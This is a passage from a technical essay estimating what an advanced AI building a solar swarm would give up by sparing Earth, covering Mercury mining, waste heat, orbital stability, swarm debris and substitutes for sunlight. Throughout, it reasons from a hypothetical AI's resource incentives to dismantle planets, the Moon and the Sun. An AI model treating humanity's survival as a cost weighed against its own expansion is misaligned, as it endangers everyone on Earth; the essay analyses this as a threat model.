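Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to show that humanity could send probes to every reachable galaxy using very little energy, which the swarm would supply. The full plan for building the swarm appears only in the March 2013 preprint, and the published article cuts almost all of it.

They assume that machines can do any task people can do, including building more machines. The rest of the plan depends on five assumptions:

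- One-third of the sunlight that falls on a collector reaches Mercury as useful power.
- Construction starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface.
- A tenth of the power launches material into space, for instance with electromagnetic launchers called mass drivers. The rest goes into breaking chemical bonds and reprocessing, or is lost.
- Turning launched material into collectors and moving them into orbit takes five years.
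- Half of the planet is suitable for collectors.

New collectors send more power to Mercury, which launches more material. Each square metre receives about 9,100 watts of sunlight, so its contribution to launching is

9,100 W × ⅓ × ⅒ ≈ 300 W

Another square metre of collector requires 7.8 kilograms of Mercury, half of it waste. Lifting a kilogram off the planet takes about 9 million joules:

(7.8 kg × 9 × 10⁶ J/kg) ÷ 300 W ≈ 2.3 × 10⁵ s

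or 2.7 days. A collector launches the material for its own replacement in under three days, and the replacement then takes five years to arrive. In that time the first collector has launched enough for nearly 700 more. The power supply therefore jumps every five years at first, before the jumps blur into steady exponential growth.

Armstrong and Sandberg find that dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days. A rough reconstruction of the loop from the numbers above gives 33 to 36 years, which is close enough to suggest that the result depends on little else. If processing takes one year instead of five, the reconstruction gives 9 or 10 years. If processing still takes five years but the collectors are as light as statites, it gives about 12 years, and the builder would need only a tiny part of the planet.

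They admit that their assumptions are averages. Early collectors are easy to place, while later ones have to fit among the others. The surface has less iron than the core, so more of the early material is waste. Towards the end there is little gravity left to overcome, so chemical processing takes a larger share of the energy. They argue that none of this changes the outcome much, because growth is exponential as long as the loop works at all.

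The completion date depends heavily on the growth rate. Growing from one square kilometre to a complete sphere takes about 55 doublings, so the 31-year schedule implies an average doubling time of nearly seven months. With a doubling time of four weeks, it would take about four years, and with a doubling time of one year, about 55 years.

### Too hot to mine

*Eternity in six hours* leaves out the heat that the launches would produce on Mercury. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post about the plan, calculates that if the Sun's whole output ended up as heat on Mercury, the surface would have to reach 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away. The plan does not use quite that much power, but it launches most of Mercury in the last four years. Even if the launches were spread evenly over those years, the nine-tenths of the power that does not lift material would heat the surface to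 about 13,000 kelvin.

(Mirrors alone could not deliver so much power, since no arrangement of mirrors can make a target hotter than the Sun's own surface. Armstrong and Sandberg avoid that limit by converting the sunlight first and beaming the power to Mercury. The heat is still a problem once it gets there.)

Tantalum hafnium carbide, which the post gives as the material with the highest melting point, melts at around 4,000 kelvin. Rock and iron boil by about 3,000 kelvin and melt at about 2,000. The post assumes, more generously than Armstrong and Sandberg, that half of the power lifts material and only the other half becomes heat. On that assumption, these are the times needed to remove all of Mercury:

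| Surface temperature | Time to remove Mercury |
|---|---|
| 4,000 K | about 50 years |
| 3,000 K | 170 years |
| 2,000 K | 850 years |
| 1,000 K | 14,000 years |

If only a tenth of the power lifted material and the rest heated the surface, every duration would be nine times longer. This seems to rule out the 31-year schedule as written.

The objection is much weaker against building a swarm in a few decades, because the builder may not need most of Mercury. The post suggests thinner collectors. A complete swarm of statites would take about one five-thousandth of Mercury's mass. Launchers could lift that much in a little over four years with the surface at 1,000 kelvin, or in about 100 days at 2,000 kelvin.

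Another of the post's suggestions, storing the heat inside Mercury, would not work because full solar power would melt the whole planet within hours. Large scoops in orbit could catch material thrown a few hundred metres up, so most of the heat would appear in the scoops rather than on the ground. The most promising suggestion is to mine the asteroids, which are scattered and can cool separately. The asteroid belt contains only 2.4 × 10²¹ kilograms, less than a hundredth of Mercury's mass but nearly 40 times what the statites need.

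Mining Earth also wouldn't help an AI that was short of time because waste heat limited how fast it could mine. A larger body has more surface to radiate from, but its stronger gravity makes every kilogram harder to lift, and for bodies of equal density the two effects cancel. Earth has 6.8 times Mercury's surface area, and launching a kilogram from it takes 6.9 times as much energy. At the same temperature, the two planets would supply material at nearly the same rate. A large asteroid would too, as long as lifting its rock took more energy than processing it. An AI in a hurry would therefore get material faster by mining many smaller bodies at once than by mining Earth.

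### What is known about the pace

Very few people have studied how quickly advanced AI could build such things. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Denain and Ho, who write for the research group Epoch AI, complain that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become but much less about how difficult particular technologies are. As an example of a bold forecast, they cite Ajeya Cotra's prediction that AI systems will probably develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two of a vast population of superhuman AI agents starting work.

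Denain and Ho treat *Eternity in six hours* as a striking example of the engineering studies they would like to see, though it makes no explicit assumptions about AI. They could think of only one public study that does, in which Damon Binder designs a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and finds that the system could double in weeks.

If the same doubling time held in space, the 55 doublings would take a few years. That is a large assumption, because Binder's result concerns a power system, and a swarm also needs mines, launchers and factories that work in a vacuum. The *Dyson Sphere FAQ* guesses that self-replicating machines could convert the asteroid belt and minor moons in a few years, and that larger planets would take 10 to 1,000 times longer. For a Mercury-sized project, any estimate from a few years to several centuries seems defensible. The low end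 is much more plausible for a swarm of thin collectors, which would also have no use for Earth's mass.

### The energy needed to take planets apart

A planet's binding energy is the energy needed to pull it apart against its own gravity. For a ball of uniform density with mass M and radius R, it is

E = 3GM² / 5R

where G is the gravitational constant. For Earth this gives 2.2 × 10³² joules, which the Sun puts out in about a week. Armstrong and Sandberg give 1.80 × 10³⁰ joules for Mercury, or 78 minutes of sunlight.

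| Planet | Binding energy, as time of full solar output | Energy per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 1.3 hours | 5.5 MJ |
| Mars | 3.5 hours | 7.6 MJ |
| Venus | 4.7 days | 32 MJ |
| Earth | 6.8 days | 38 MJ |
| Uranus | 1.0 year | 140 MJ |
| Neptune | 1.4 years | 170 MJ |
| Saturn | 18 years | 390 MJ |
| Jupiter | 170 years | 1,100 MJ |

Real planets are denser in the middle, so pulling them apart against their own gravity takes more energy than if their density were uniform, about 10 percent more for Earth and perhaps 25 percent more for Jupiter. Even with that increase, Dyson's figure for Jupiter, 800 years of the Sun's output, is about four times the energy needed to overcome gravity alone. His figure was for the energy to "disassemble and rearrange" the planet, and he did not show how he arrived at it.

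A kilogram of Earth takes seven times as much energy to extract as a kilogram of Mercury, and slightly more than a kilogram of Venus. An AI that mined the rocky planets in increasing order of energy per kilogram would reach Earth last.

The giant planets are worse sources of heavy elements than they appear in the table, because much of what the builder lifts is gas. If all of Jupiter's hydrogen and helium has to be lifted too, each kilogram of heavy elements takes 8 to 19 billion joules, 200 to 500 times as much as a kilogram of Earth. Uranus, which is mostly heavy elements, is a much better source. Each kilogram of them takes about 155 to 185 million joules, four or five times as much as a kilogram of Earth.

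An AI that can mine Uranus could leave Earth alone and take an equal mass of heavy elements from Uranus instead. This would take an extra 7 to 9 × 10³² joules once, or three to four weeks of the Sun's output. That extra energy limits what Earth's mass is worth to the AI. Earth receives that much energy as sunlight in 130 to 160 million years. Inefficient machinery could easily raise the energy needed tenfold, and the material would take about 15 years to fall from Uranus to the inner solar system, so the substitution better suits an AI that can wait. It also works only while Uranus has material to spare, because an AI already using every planet would have less material if it gave up Earth.

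### When Earth's matter would be wanted anyway

Some projects could use all the matter there is. One is a very large, cold swarm for computing, although by Wright's estimate its computing rate grows only with the fourth root of its mass:

(5.84 ÷ 11.81)^¼ ≈ 0.84

The two numbers are the masses of the rocky planets without and with Earth, in units of 10²⁴ kilograms. If an AI could use only the rocky planets, sparing Earth would halve its material but reduce its computing by only 16 percent. If it could also use the giant planets' heavy elements, sparing Earth would reduce its computing by 0.25 to 0.4 percent.

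The fourth root applies when the extra matter goes into a larger shell. If the AI wants the matter for the computers themselves, Earth could be worth more. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026) notes that radiative cooling limits how much power such computers can use in a given space at a given temperature.

How much computing hardware the Sun can run depends on the power each kilogram uses. A rack of AI chips from 2024 draws about 120 kilowatts and has a mass of about 1.4 tonnes, or nearly 90 watts per kilogram. At that rate, 4.3 × 10²⁴ kilograms of machines would use the Sun's entire output. Mercury, Venus and Mars have a combined mass of 5.8 × 10²⁴ kilograms, so the AI would run out of sunlight before it used up all three. They would be too small to supply enough hardware if the machines used less than about 66 watts per kilogram. A human brain uses around 14 watts per kilogram, and using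 the Sun's full output at that rate would take 4.6 Earth masses of machines. Radiators and supports would add to the mass needed in each case.

Memory is different because stored data needs little or no power. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a diamond using two kinds of carbon atom as ones and zeros could store 5 × 10²² bits per gram. An AI that always wanted more memory would have a use for all the suitable material, so sparing Earth would reduce its supply by Earth's full share. For diamond, that share is small because Earth has little carbon for its size, while the Sun contains more than 900 Earth masses of carbon, or 0.28 percent of the Sun's mass.

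The main materials for collectors are common. Mercury is about 70 percent metal, mostly iron, and *Natural and Artificial Spectral Edges in Exoplanets* (2017) favours silicon for very large solar arrays because it is more abundant in the universe than other solar cell materials. Rarer metals such as hafnium and tantalum are more likely to make Earth valuable out of proportion to its mass. If Venus, Mars and Mercury contain them in roughly the same proportions as Earth, then Earth has about half of what the rocky planets can supply. Judging by its iron, the Sun probably has over a thousand times as much of them as Earth does, but star lifting is a far bigger undertaking than mining.

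Taking only part of Earth would be a poor compromise. Even a swarm of statites would need a hundred-thousandth of the planet's mass, equal to a layer of rock about 46 metres deep over the whole surface. Heat is a tighter limit. To protect today's climate, the AI would have to keep the heat added by mining and launching to about 3 watts per square metre, or 1.5 × 10¹⁵ watts in all. If half the energy became heat, it could launch about 8 × 10¹⁴ kilograms a year, roughly eight times what people now extract from the ground. At that rate, launching the material for the statites would take about 80,000 years.

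## Keeping Earth's orbit stable and its surroundings clear of debris

An AI could leave Earth intact and sunlit and still change its climate by rearranging the rest of the solar system. The Sun's mass sets the size of Earth's orbit, the other planets slowly alter the orbit's shape, and the Moon helps steady the tilt of Earth's axis. Broken collectors and dust from the swarm can also drift into the keep-out zone or hit Earth.

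### How the planets and the Moon affect Earth's climate

Astronomers describe how stretched an orbit is by its eccentricity, which is 0 for a circle and close to 1 for a very long oval. The pull of the other planets makes Earth's eccentricity vary between about 0 and 0.06, mainly in cycles of about 100,000 and 400,000 years. The tilt of Earth's axis varies between 21.5 and 24.5 degrees every 41,000 years. These Milankovitch cycles helped set the timing of the recent ice ages. They barely change the sunlight Earth receives over a whole year, which is proportional to

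1 / √(1 − e²)

where e is the eccentricity. Even e = 0.06 adds less than 0.2 percent. But the cycles shift sunlight between seasons and latitudes, and growing or shrinking ice sheets amplify the effect.

Jupiter influences Earth's orbit more than any other planet does. In *Quantifying the Influence of Jupiter on the Earth's Orbital Cycles*, Horner, Vervoort and colleagues (2019) ran 159,201 simulations of the eight planets, each lasting up to ten million years. They started Jupiter between 3.2 and 7.2 AU from the Sun (it is now at 5.2 AU), with an eccentricity between 0 and 0.4, and started the other planets on their present orbits. In about 74 percent of the runs, a planet hit the Sun or another planet, or strayed 40 AU from the Sun. *The role of Jupiter in driving Earth's orbital evolution* (2015) reports instability even for circular orbits with Jupiter near 4.25 and 4.95 AU, where its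 period forms a simple ratio with Saturn's and their tugs add up.

In most of the stable runs, Earth's eccentricity stayed below 0.1, which raises the sunlight Earth receives in a year by at most 0.5 percent. That increase is within the strictest limit for today's climate.

These results are a warning against moving Jupiter, but they say little about dismantling it, since every run included a Jupiter of full mass. Lacki gives a formula for roughly how long a planet takes to change another orbit substantially. For a planet of mass m at distance p from the Sun, acting on an orbit of radius a and period T, the time is

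T × (M/m) × (p/a)³ if the planet is farther out

T × (M/m) × (a/p)² if it is closer in

where M is the Sun's mass. The table applies the formula to orbits at Earth's distance and at Mercury's, where the swarm might be.

| Planet | Effect at Earth's distance | Effect at Mercury's distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 40 million years | – |
| Venus | 780,000 years | 640,000 years |
| Earth | 330,000 years | 1.4 million years |
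| Mars | 11 million years | 45 million years |
| Jupiter | 150,000 years | 610,000 years |
| Saturn | 3.1 million years | 13 million years |

Removing Mercury would make no noticeable difference to Earth for millions of years. Removing either Venus or Jupiter would end Earth's most regular orbital cycle, which lasts 405,000 years and depends on both planets, and would change the timing of future ice ages. Without Jupiter, Earth's orbit would also change shape more slowly. Taking Jupiter apart would need the Sun's whole output for about two centuries, which is too short for dangerous resonances to build up. The immediate effect of removing Jupiter would be to shrink Earth's orbit by only about 500 kilometres, because Jupiter's average pull on Earth is outward and about 3 millionths as strong as the Sun's.

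Mars matters even less. *The Dependence of Earth Milankovitch Cycles on Martian Mass* (Kane, Vervoort and Horner, 2025) reports 22 simulations of 100 million years each, with Mars's mass set from zero to ten times its real value. Without Mars, a 2.4-million-year cycle in Earth's eccentricity disappeared, but the 405,000-year cycle continued. With Mars at ten times its real mass, Earth's tilt cycle lengthened from about 41,000 years to between 45,000 and 55,000.

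The Moon is a more tempting source of material than its size suggests, because it has over a thousand times the mass of a complete swarm of statites at Mercury's distance. Without it, ocean tides would immediately shrink to about a third of their present height. The effect on Earth's tilt would be slower. Vervoort, Horner and colleagues (2022), in *System Architecture and Planetary Obliquity*, estimate the length of the tilt cycle from two slower motions, the 25,700-year wobble of Earth's axis and the 68,000-year turning of its orbital plane:

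1/25,700 − 1/68,000 ≈ 1/41,000

The Moon causes about two-thirds of the wobble in Earth's axis. Without it, the axis would take about 80,000 years to complete a wobble, close to the 68,000 years that the orbital plane takes. When the two periods nearly match, small changes in tilt can build up into large ones. Kane and colleagues say the Moon prevents chaotic swings in the tilt, but Vervoort and colleagues cite newer work suggesting that the tilt would stay fairly steady without it. Sparing the Moon as a precaution would add only 1.2 percent to the mass that the AI gives up.

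### The pull of shells, rings and a lighter Sun

An even shell outside Earth's orbit exerts no net pull on Earth, just as it exerts none on the Sun. Consider two matching narrow cones extending from Earth to the shell in opposite directions. If the shell is twice as far away on one side, the cone on that side takes in four times as much material, but each kilogram pulls only a quarter as hard, so the two pulls cancel. The same is true for every such pair of cones. An even shell inside Earth's orbit pulls on Earth as if all its mass were at the centre, so spreading Mercury's material evenly around the Sun would hardly affect Earth's orbit.

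A ring's pull does not cancel in this way. If Earth is inside a ring and in the same plane, the nearest part of the ring pulls harder than the rest, and the net force is outward. Lacki's formula also works for rings, because astronomers calculate a planet's slow effects by treating its mass as spread around its orbit. A ring at 2 AU with Jupiter's mass would change Earth's orbit substantially in about 8,400 years, 18 times faster than Jupiter does.

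A ring in Earth's orbital plane would mostly turn the long axis of Earth's orbit. But if the ring were tilted more than 39 degrees from that plane, the Lidov–Kozai effect could stretch Earth's nearly circular orbit into a long oval, which would ruin the climate.

A lopsided swarm endangers Earth's orbit mainly when it is about as massive as a giant planet, and most proposed swarms are far lighter. Even if the builder gathered all the silicon in Peters's partial sphere into one ring at 2.13 AU, the ring would take about 150 million years to have a comparable effect.

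Removing mass from the Sun would have a more direct effect. The Sun pulls Earth straight towards itself, which leaves Earth's angular momentum unchanged. Per kilogram, this is the orbital speed v times the distance r. On a circular orbit v = √(GM/r), so

v × r = √(GMr)

If Earth's orbital angular momentum stays constant while the Sun slowly loses mass, the orbit widens in inverse proportion to the Sun's mass. If the Sun lost 1 percent of its mass, Earth would orbit 1 percent farther away and receive 2 percent less sunlight, even if the Sun stayed as bright. Keeping today's climate would therefore limit the loss to at most 0.3 to 0.65 percent of the Sun's mass, or about 1,000 to 2,200 Earth masses. The real limit is lower because a lighter Sun is also dimmer.

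Only star lifting could remove that much mass from the Sun, and Earth's orbit widens only if the material ends up outside it. Moving planets has very little effect by comparison. If the builder spread all of Mercury and Venus evenly over a shell outside Earth's orbit, Earth would move outward by about 400 kilometres.

### How quickly an unsteered swarm breaks up

In a full, unsteered swarm at Mercury's distance, a typical collector has its first collision after about two weeks. Lacki's collision time is inversely proportional to the fraction of the sky the swarm covers, so at 1 percent coverage the first collision would come after about four years. The swarm therefore needs steering from early in construction.

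The swarm is then destroyed in much less than the collision time. In Lacki's simulations, the first crashes produce fragments too small to shatter a collector, but these dig craters and throw out larger pieces that can. The cascade is faster at higher speeds, so a full swarm that would last a little over two days at Earth's distance from the Sun would last only about six hours at Mercury's. Sparse swarms last far longer. In a swarm of about 340 planet-sized sheets at 1 AU, a typical sheet would go a million years before being hit, though once the cascade started, the swarm would last only about 41,000 years.

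A builder who keeps each stream of collectors at its own distance from the Sun can further reduce collision damage by tilting each stream only slightly more than the last. Neighbouring collectors then move in almost the same direction, and they should not shatter if they collide at less than about 0.3 kilometres a second. However, this arrangement crowds the collectors together, so it does not delay the first collisions. Even gentle bumps gradually randomise the orbits, and Lacki estimates that the whole swarm could be destroyed after perhaps tens of collision times. Wide gaps between the streams would slow this process.

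The planets would eventually disturb even a perfectly ordered swarm. Lacki suggests that builders who wanted a swarm to last unattended might remove every planet. This gives an AI a reason to destroy Earth even if it has no use for the material, but a weak one if it is going to maintain the swarm anyway.

### Structures that stay in place without steering

A few large structures could hold their position without active control, but they do not offer an easy way to protect Earth. *Ringworlds and Dyson spheres can be stable* (McInnes, 2025) examines rigid rings and shells around one of two bodies that orbit each other. A shell can stay centred on the lighter body if that body has less than a ninth of their combined mass, but a shell around the heavier body is always unstable. The Sun outweighs every planet, so this cannot stabilise a shell around it. A shell at 2 AU drifting at one metre a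 second would reach Earth's orbit in about 4,700 years.

A shell around Earth could be stable, but the effect holding it in place would be weak. By McInnes's equations, the shell would take about 330 years to swing out of place and back if the Moon did not interfere.

In later work on hovering structures, McInnes finds that a uniform disc held up by sunlight is always unstable. A thin reflector mounted on a heavy ring can be stable if its height above the Sun is more than about 0.7 times the ring's radius. Such a reflector covers at most the part of the sky within 55 degrees of the point directly above it. Suppose the builder put one above each pole of the Sun and they did not disturb each other. Together they would cover

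1 − cos 55° ≈ 0.42

of the sky and leave Earth in full sunlight all year. But the AI would give up 58 percent of the Sun's output, equivalent to $98 billion of Arnault's fortune.

A self-stabilizing cloud of statites would intercept more light, but the outer statites must be lighter because less sunlight reaches them. Where the inner ones block 63 percent of the light, a statite can have only 37 percent of the mass per square metre of an unshaded one. Cutting a gap for Earth would give the cloud another edge, and McInnes warns, in a passage quoted by Centauri Dreams, that scattered light can make the edge of the cloud unstable.

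### How much of the upkeep is for Earth

Earth's gravity adds a little to the steering that a full swarm needs anyway. To cancel a planet's slow effect, a collector has to change its speed by roughly its orbital speed over the time given in the table. At Mercury's distance, for Earth, that is

48,000 m/s ÷ 1.4 million years ≈ 3.5 cm/s per year

Offsetting the pull of Jupiter and Venus together takes a velocity change of about 15 centimetres a second per year, so Earth adds a little less than a quarter. If the AI removed Jupiter and Venus, Earth would become the main disturbance, but the total would be much smaller. Uneven heating also pushes thin collectors off course, and Lacki finds that inside Venus's orbit this may matter more than the planets.

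Sunlight can supply the correction. It pushes on one of the 2013 mirrors hard enough to change the mirror's speed by about 490 metres a second each year. Countering Earth's pull takes less than a ten-thousandth of that, which the mirror could get by tilting a few thousandths of a degree.

Failed collectors matter more to Earth than its own pull on the swarm does. If they drift at random through a full swarm, the fraction of Earth's sunlight they block is about equal to the fraction of the swarm that has failed. Keeping that below 0.6 percent protects today's climate. If the builder removes each failed collector within two weeks, the collectors need to work for only about six years on average:

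14 days ÷ 0.006 ≈ 2,300 days

The AI would have to remove failed collectors within about two weeks anyway to protect the swarm, because a drifting collector would hit another one in about that time. Clearing them from Earth's cone of sunlight should therefore add almost nothing to the upkeep.

Dust could be an exception. Sunlight blows the finest grains out of the solar system, and Earth would catch about the same share of them as of the sunlight, 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. If a complete swarm of statites turned to dust and blew away evenly, about 29 million tonnes would reach Earth. That is similar to the mass of haze from the 1991 eruption of Pinatubo, which cooled the planet by about half a degree. If the 2013 mirrors turned to dust in the same way, 77 billion tonnes would reach Earth, or 150 grams per square metre, enough to black out the sky. An AI would already have a strong reason to prevent this,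 because it would lose the whole swarm.

The AI might, however, tolerate losing a little material to slow wear. Earth naturally collects roughly 15,000 tonnes of space dust a year. If a swarm lost a ten-thousandth of its mass each year as fine dust, statites would add only about 3,000 tonnes to that, but the 2013 mirrors would add nearly 8 million. A builder using heavy collectors might therefore have to control dust more strictly to protect Earth than to maintain the swarm.

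## Substitutes for natural sunlight and for Earth itself

An AI could also replace natural sunlight, or give up Earth and keep only its people. Most of these substitutes take far less power than leaving a gap in the swarm. Each fraction in the table is the power needed divided by the Sun's output. If the swarm turns only a third of its sunlight into electricity, the fractions below the first row triple.

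| What the AI provides | Power | Fraction of the Sun's output | Share of Arnault's fortune | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight through a plain gap at Mercury's distance | 5 × 10²¹ W | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | $2.3 million | nothing |
| Artificial sunlight for the whole Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ W | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $97 | the real Sun |
| Only the light plants use | 10¹⁷ W | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $43 | natural warmth and weather |
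| The same light, on cropland only | 3 × 10¹⁵ W | 7 × 10⁻¹² | $1.30 | nearly all wild ecosystems |
| People in habitats, eating food grown under lamps | 4–8 × 10¹³ W | 1–2 × 10⁻¹³ | 2–4 cents | Earth |
| Emulated minds as efficient as brains | 2 × 10¹¹ W | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | less than a hundredth of a cent | human bodies |

### Relaying sunlight with mirrors

A hole about 2,500 kilometres in radius in a swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun would let through enough sunlight to light Earth, if mirrors behind the swarm redirected the light that would otherwise miss the planet.

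Those mirrors would have to be enormous, because no arrangement of mirrors or lenses can make a patch of sky look brighter than the surface of the Sun. For Earth to get full daylight, the mirrors have to fill as much of its sky as the Sun does now, a disc about half a degree wide. The light spreading out from the pinhole fills such a disc 25.6 million kilometres behind the swarm, where the disc's radius is

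25.6 million km × (695,700 ÷ 57.9 million) ≈ 307,000 km

Each ray then has to turn by less than one degree to reach Earth. If it bounces off two mirrors set at about 45 degrees, the mirrors need a total area of roughly 8 × 10¹⁷ square metres, or 0.002 percent of the swarm's area. They would cut the loss from 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's output to nearly Earth's share, 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Saving a watt this way takes about 1.4 times the area needed to collect one in the main swarm, compared with 11 times for the rings of collectors that would catch stray light farther out. The pinhole and the mirrors would both have to keep pace with Earth.

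Engineers planning much smaller mirrors face the same optical limit. Essunfeld, Takubo and colleagues (2026), in *Doubling Sunlight for a Human Mars Base With Orbiting Solar Reflectors*, explain that a flat mirror projects an image of the Sun's disc, with a radius of

b = D tan(α/2)

where D is the distance from the mirror to the ground and α is the Sun's apparent width. From their lowest orbit, 508 kilometres above Mars, the spot is about 1.5 kilometres in radius even when the mirror is directly overhead. They calculate that doubling the average sunlight at a single base would take about 1,400 square kilometres of mirrors, which is far more than the area of the spot, partly because each mirror passes over the base only briefly.

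The company Reflect Orbital proposes a prototype mirror near Earth, 18 metres on a side. *Atmospheric Light Pollution by Proposed Reflect Orbital Space Mirrors* (2026) estimates that the mirror would light a circle 2.5 kilometres in radius about four times as brightly as the full Moon, delivering 0.0096 watts per square metre. Matching strong midday sunlight, about 1,000 watts per square metre, would take about 100,000 of these mirrors overhead at once. The mirrors would be useless behind a finished swarm with no gap, because no sunlight would reach them.

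### Lamps for a whole planet

Lasers can avoid the brightness limit because they make new light from electricity and shed the waste heat elsewhere. Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, proposes shading Earth from the ageing Sun once it has become too bright and lighting the planet with lasers instead. Fusion reactors floating in the atmospheres of the giant planets would beam power to a 15-kilometre-wide laser array, which would send Earth 173,000 terawatts of light with a natural mix of colours but without the most harmful ultraviolet.

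Harry calculates that the giant planets contain enough hydrogen and helium to keep this going for 9.1 × 10¹⁵ years. (The paper's fuel rate of 300 kilograms a second is too low. Its own figure for the energy in a kilogram of fuel implies about 1,300, which does agree with the lifetime.)

To preserve day and night when Earth's rotation has slowed, Harry would also put an artificial sun about 10 kilometres wide in orbit around Earth. For today's 24-hour day, the paper's formula gives an altitude of about 20,000 kilometres. At that height, the artificial sun would have to be nearly 190 kilometres wide to look as large as the Sun. It would also rise in the west, because it would circle Earth faster than Earth turns. A lamp near L1 would rise in the east, since Earth would turn beneath it as it does beneath the Sun, but it would have to be about 14,000 kilometres across, slightly wider than Earth,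 to look the right size. A smaller lamp could deliver the same light, but shadows would have hard edges and looking at it would be even more dangerous than looking at the Sun.

An AI with a swarm has no need of fusion for this. If its lamps are 80 percent efficient, full artificial sunlight takes

1.74 × 10¹⁷ W ÷ 0.8 ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁷ W

of electricity. With collectors that are one-third efficient, that uses 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ of the Sun's output. This is nearly four times Earth's share of natural sunlight, but it is also about 8,000 times less than a plain gap at Mercury's distance lets out. An AI that wanted all the light could therefore do better by closing the gap and switching on lamps, unless the lamps and their upkeep used a great deal of material. Earth would then depend on machinery. A swarm that failed and drifted apart would let sunlight back in, but if only the lamps failed, Earth would go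 dark.

The AI could save a little more than half the light by leaving out the wavelengths that plants do not use. Choosing among the remaining colours saves much less. *From physics to fixtures to food* (Kusuma, Pattison and Bugbee, 2020) gives 5.5 micromoles of photons per joule for a perfect red lamp and 4.6 for a perfect mix of red, green and blue. Photosynthesis depends on the number of photons, so red light is about 20 percent more efficient. Most crops also need some blue light, or they grow tall and spindly. The most efficient lamps for growing plants therefore combine red and blue and look magenta, which would probably matter more to people than the energy saved would matter to the AI.

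Lamps that give only plant light would leave Earth too cold. Earth would absorb about 100 watts per square metre from them and needs about 240 to stay near its present temperature. The missing 140 watts per square metre total about 7 × 10¹⁶ watts over the whole globe. An AI that generated this heat itself would need another 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. But an inner swarm that radiates evenly already sends Earth 340 watts per square metre of infrared, so the AI could supply the heat by letting about 40 percent of that through. The lamps could hang on the Earth-facing side of the foil shield, which would no longer need a hole for sunlight.

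Lighting only farmland would take much less power, because crops cover about a tenth of the world's land, or 3 percent of Earth's surface. Forests, grasslands and life in the sunlit ocean would die, and rotting vegetation would add a lot of carbon dioxide to the air. Earth would be habitable only in the narrow sense that people could still live there, farm and walk outdoors.

### An AI that wants the Sun itself

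All these fractions assume that the AI wants sunlight. Taylor's January 2025 essay *On Eating the Sun* argues that it would want the Sun's matter instead. The essay starts from the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation of the maximum speed of a one-kilogram computer. That speed is proportional to the computer's total energy, and by E = mc² nearly all of that energy is in its mass. A similar limit applies to memory. The computer need not use up its energy, because reversible computing can in principle avoid most of the losses. The AI would therefore need far more energy as material for its computers than as power to run them, and nearly all the mass within four light years is in the Sun.

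*Black Holes* (2011), which predates the present debate about AI, also uses E = mc² to argue that the Sun contains almost all the solar system's energy and is the obvious long-term resource.

The difference between the two resources is very large. The Sun's mass is equivalent to

(1.99 × 10³⁰ kg) × c² ≈ 1.8 × 10⁴⁷ J

or about 15 trillion years of sunlight at the present rate. Over the next five billion years, the Sun will radiate only about 0.03 percent of that. Earth's mass-energy is 5.4 × 10⁴¹ joules, equal to 44 million years of the Sun's whole output, while all the sunlight that falls on Earth in five billion years adds up to only 2.3 years of it. If mass-energy is what counts, Earth itself is worth about 20 million times as much as its sunlight.

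That comparison depends on technology nobody knows how to build. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases only 0.7 percent of its mass-energy, and iron, about a third of Earth's mass, releases none by fusion. Lloyd's computer is also a theoretical limit rather than a design. For an AI that uses ordinary hardware, Earth's share of the available material is a better guide to its value.

**Getting material out of the Sun.** Scoggins and Kipping (2022), in *Lazarus Stars*, trace the popularity of star lifting to David Criswell in 1985. One proposal is to heat the Sun's surface with lasers so that more of it escapes as solar wind. Lifting a kilogram from the surface takes at least

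GM/R ≈ 1.9 × 10¹¹ J

where M and R are the Sun's mass and radius. Scoggins and Kipping also cite an estimate for the laser method that is about 100 times higher.

Star lifting could keep Earth habitable for longer by removing matter from the Sun. Removing about 2 × 10¹⁹ kilograms a year would offset the Sun's slow brightening and extend its normal hydrogen-burning life from about 10 billion years to between 16 and 20 billion. This would take between 0.03 and 3 percent of the Sun's output, depending on the method.

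*On Eating the Sun* predicts a much faster process, in which machines take over at least half the Sun's mass-energy within 10,000 years, and calls that estimate conservative. Lifting half the Sun's mass in that time would mean removing it five million times faster than in the plan to preserve Earth. The essay argues that rival AIs would race to use the Sun, and that a single coordinated AI would use it too, because it could rebuild the machines later. It gives no method or energy budget.

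Pulling the whole Sun apart would take roughly 25 million years of its output. The formula for a uniform ball gives a binding energy equal to 19 million years of output. The Sun is much denser in the middle, which raises this to around 50 million years, but its hot gas already contains about half the energy needed. Removing half of the Sun would take over 10 million years of output, so doing it in 10,000 years would require more than a thousand times the Sun's present power.

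Fusion could supply that in principle, since fusing one kilogram of hydrogen releases enough energy to lift about 3,000 kilograms from the Sun's surface. The waste heat is harder to deal with. Even if only a tenth of the energy became waste heat, the machinery would give off 100 times as much heat as the Sun does now. Radiated evenly, that heat would put 34,000 watts per square metre on Earth. Roughly 80 of those watts would get past the foil shield, more than the oceans could survive. To protect Earth, the AI would have to point its radiators away, work more slowly or build a much better shield.

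**Lighting Earth without the Sun.** Leaving the Sun intact for Earth's sake would cost such an AI almost everything. The planets have only about 0.13 percent of the solar system's mass, equivalent to leaving Arnault with about $230 million of his $170 billion. But Earth needs light, not the Sun, and fusion lamps could provide it. Five billion years of present-day sunlight come to

1.74 × 10¹⁷ W × 1.58 × 10¹⁷ s ≈ 2.7 × 10³⁴ J

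and fusing hydrogen yields about 6.3 × 10¹⁴ joules per kilogram, so the fuel needed is

2.7 × 10³⁴ J ÷ 6.3 × 10¹⁴ J/kg ≈ 4.4 × 10¹⁹ kg

Before losses, the fuel would be 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of the Sun's mass. The same share of Arnault's fortune is less than $4. If the reactors were 50 percent efficient and the lamps 80 percent efficient, the AI would need more fuel, and the equivalent share would be about $9. The AI would give up far more by leaving Earth's own mass unused, about 140,000 times the mass of the fuel before losses.

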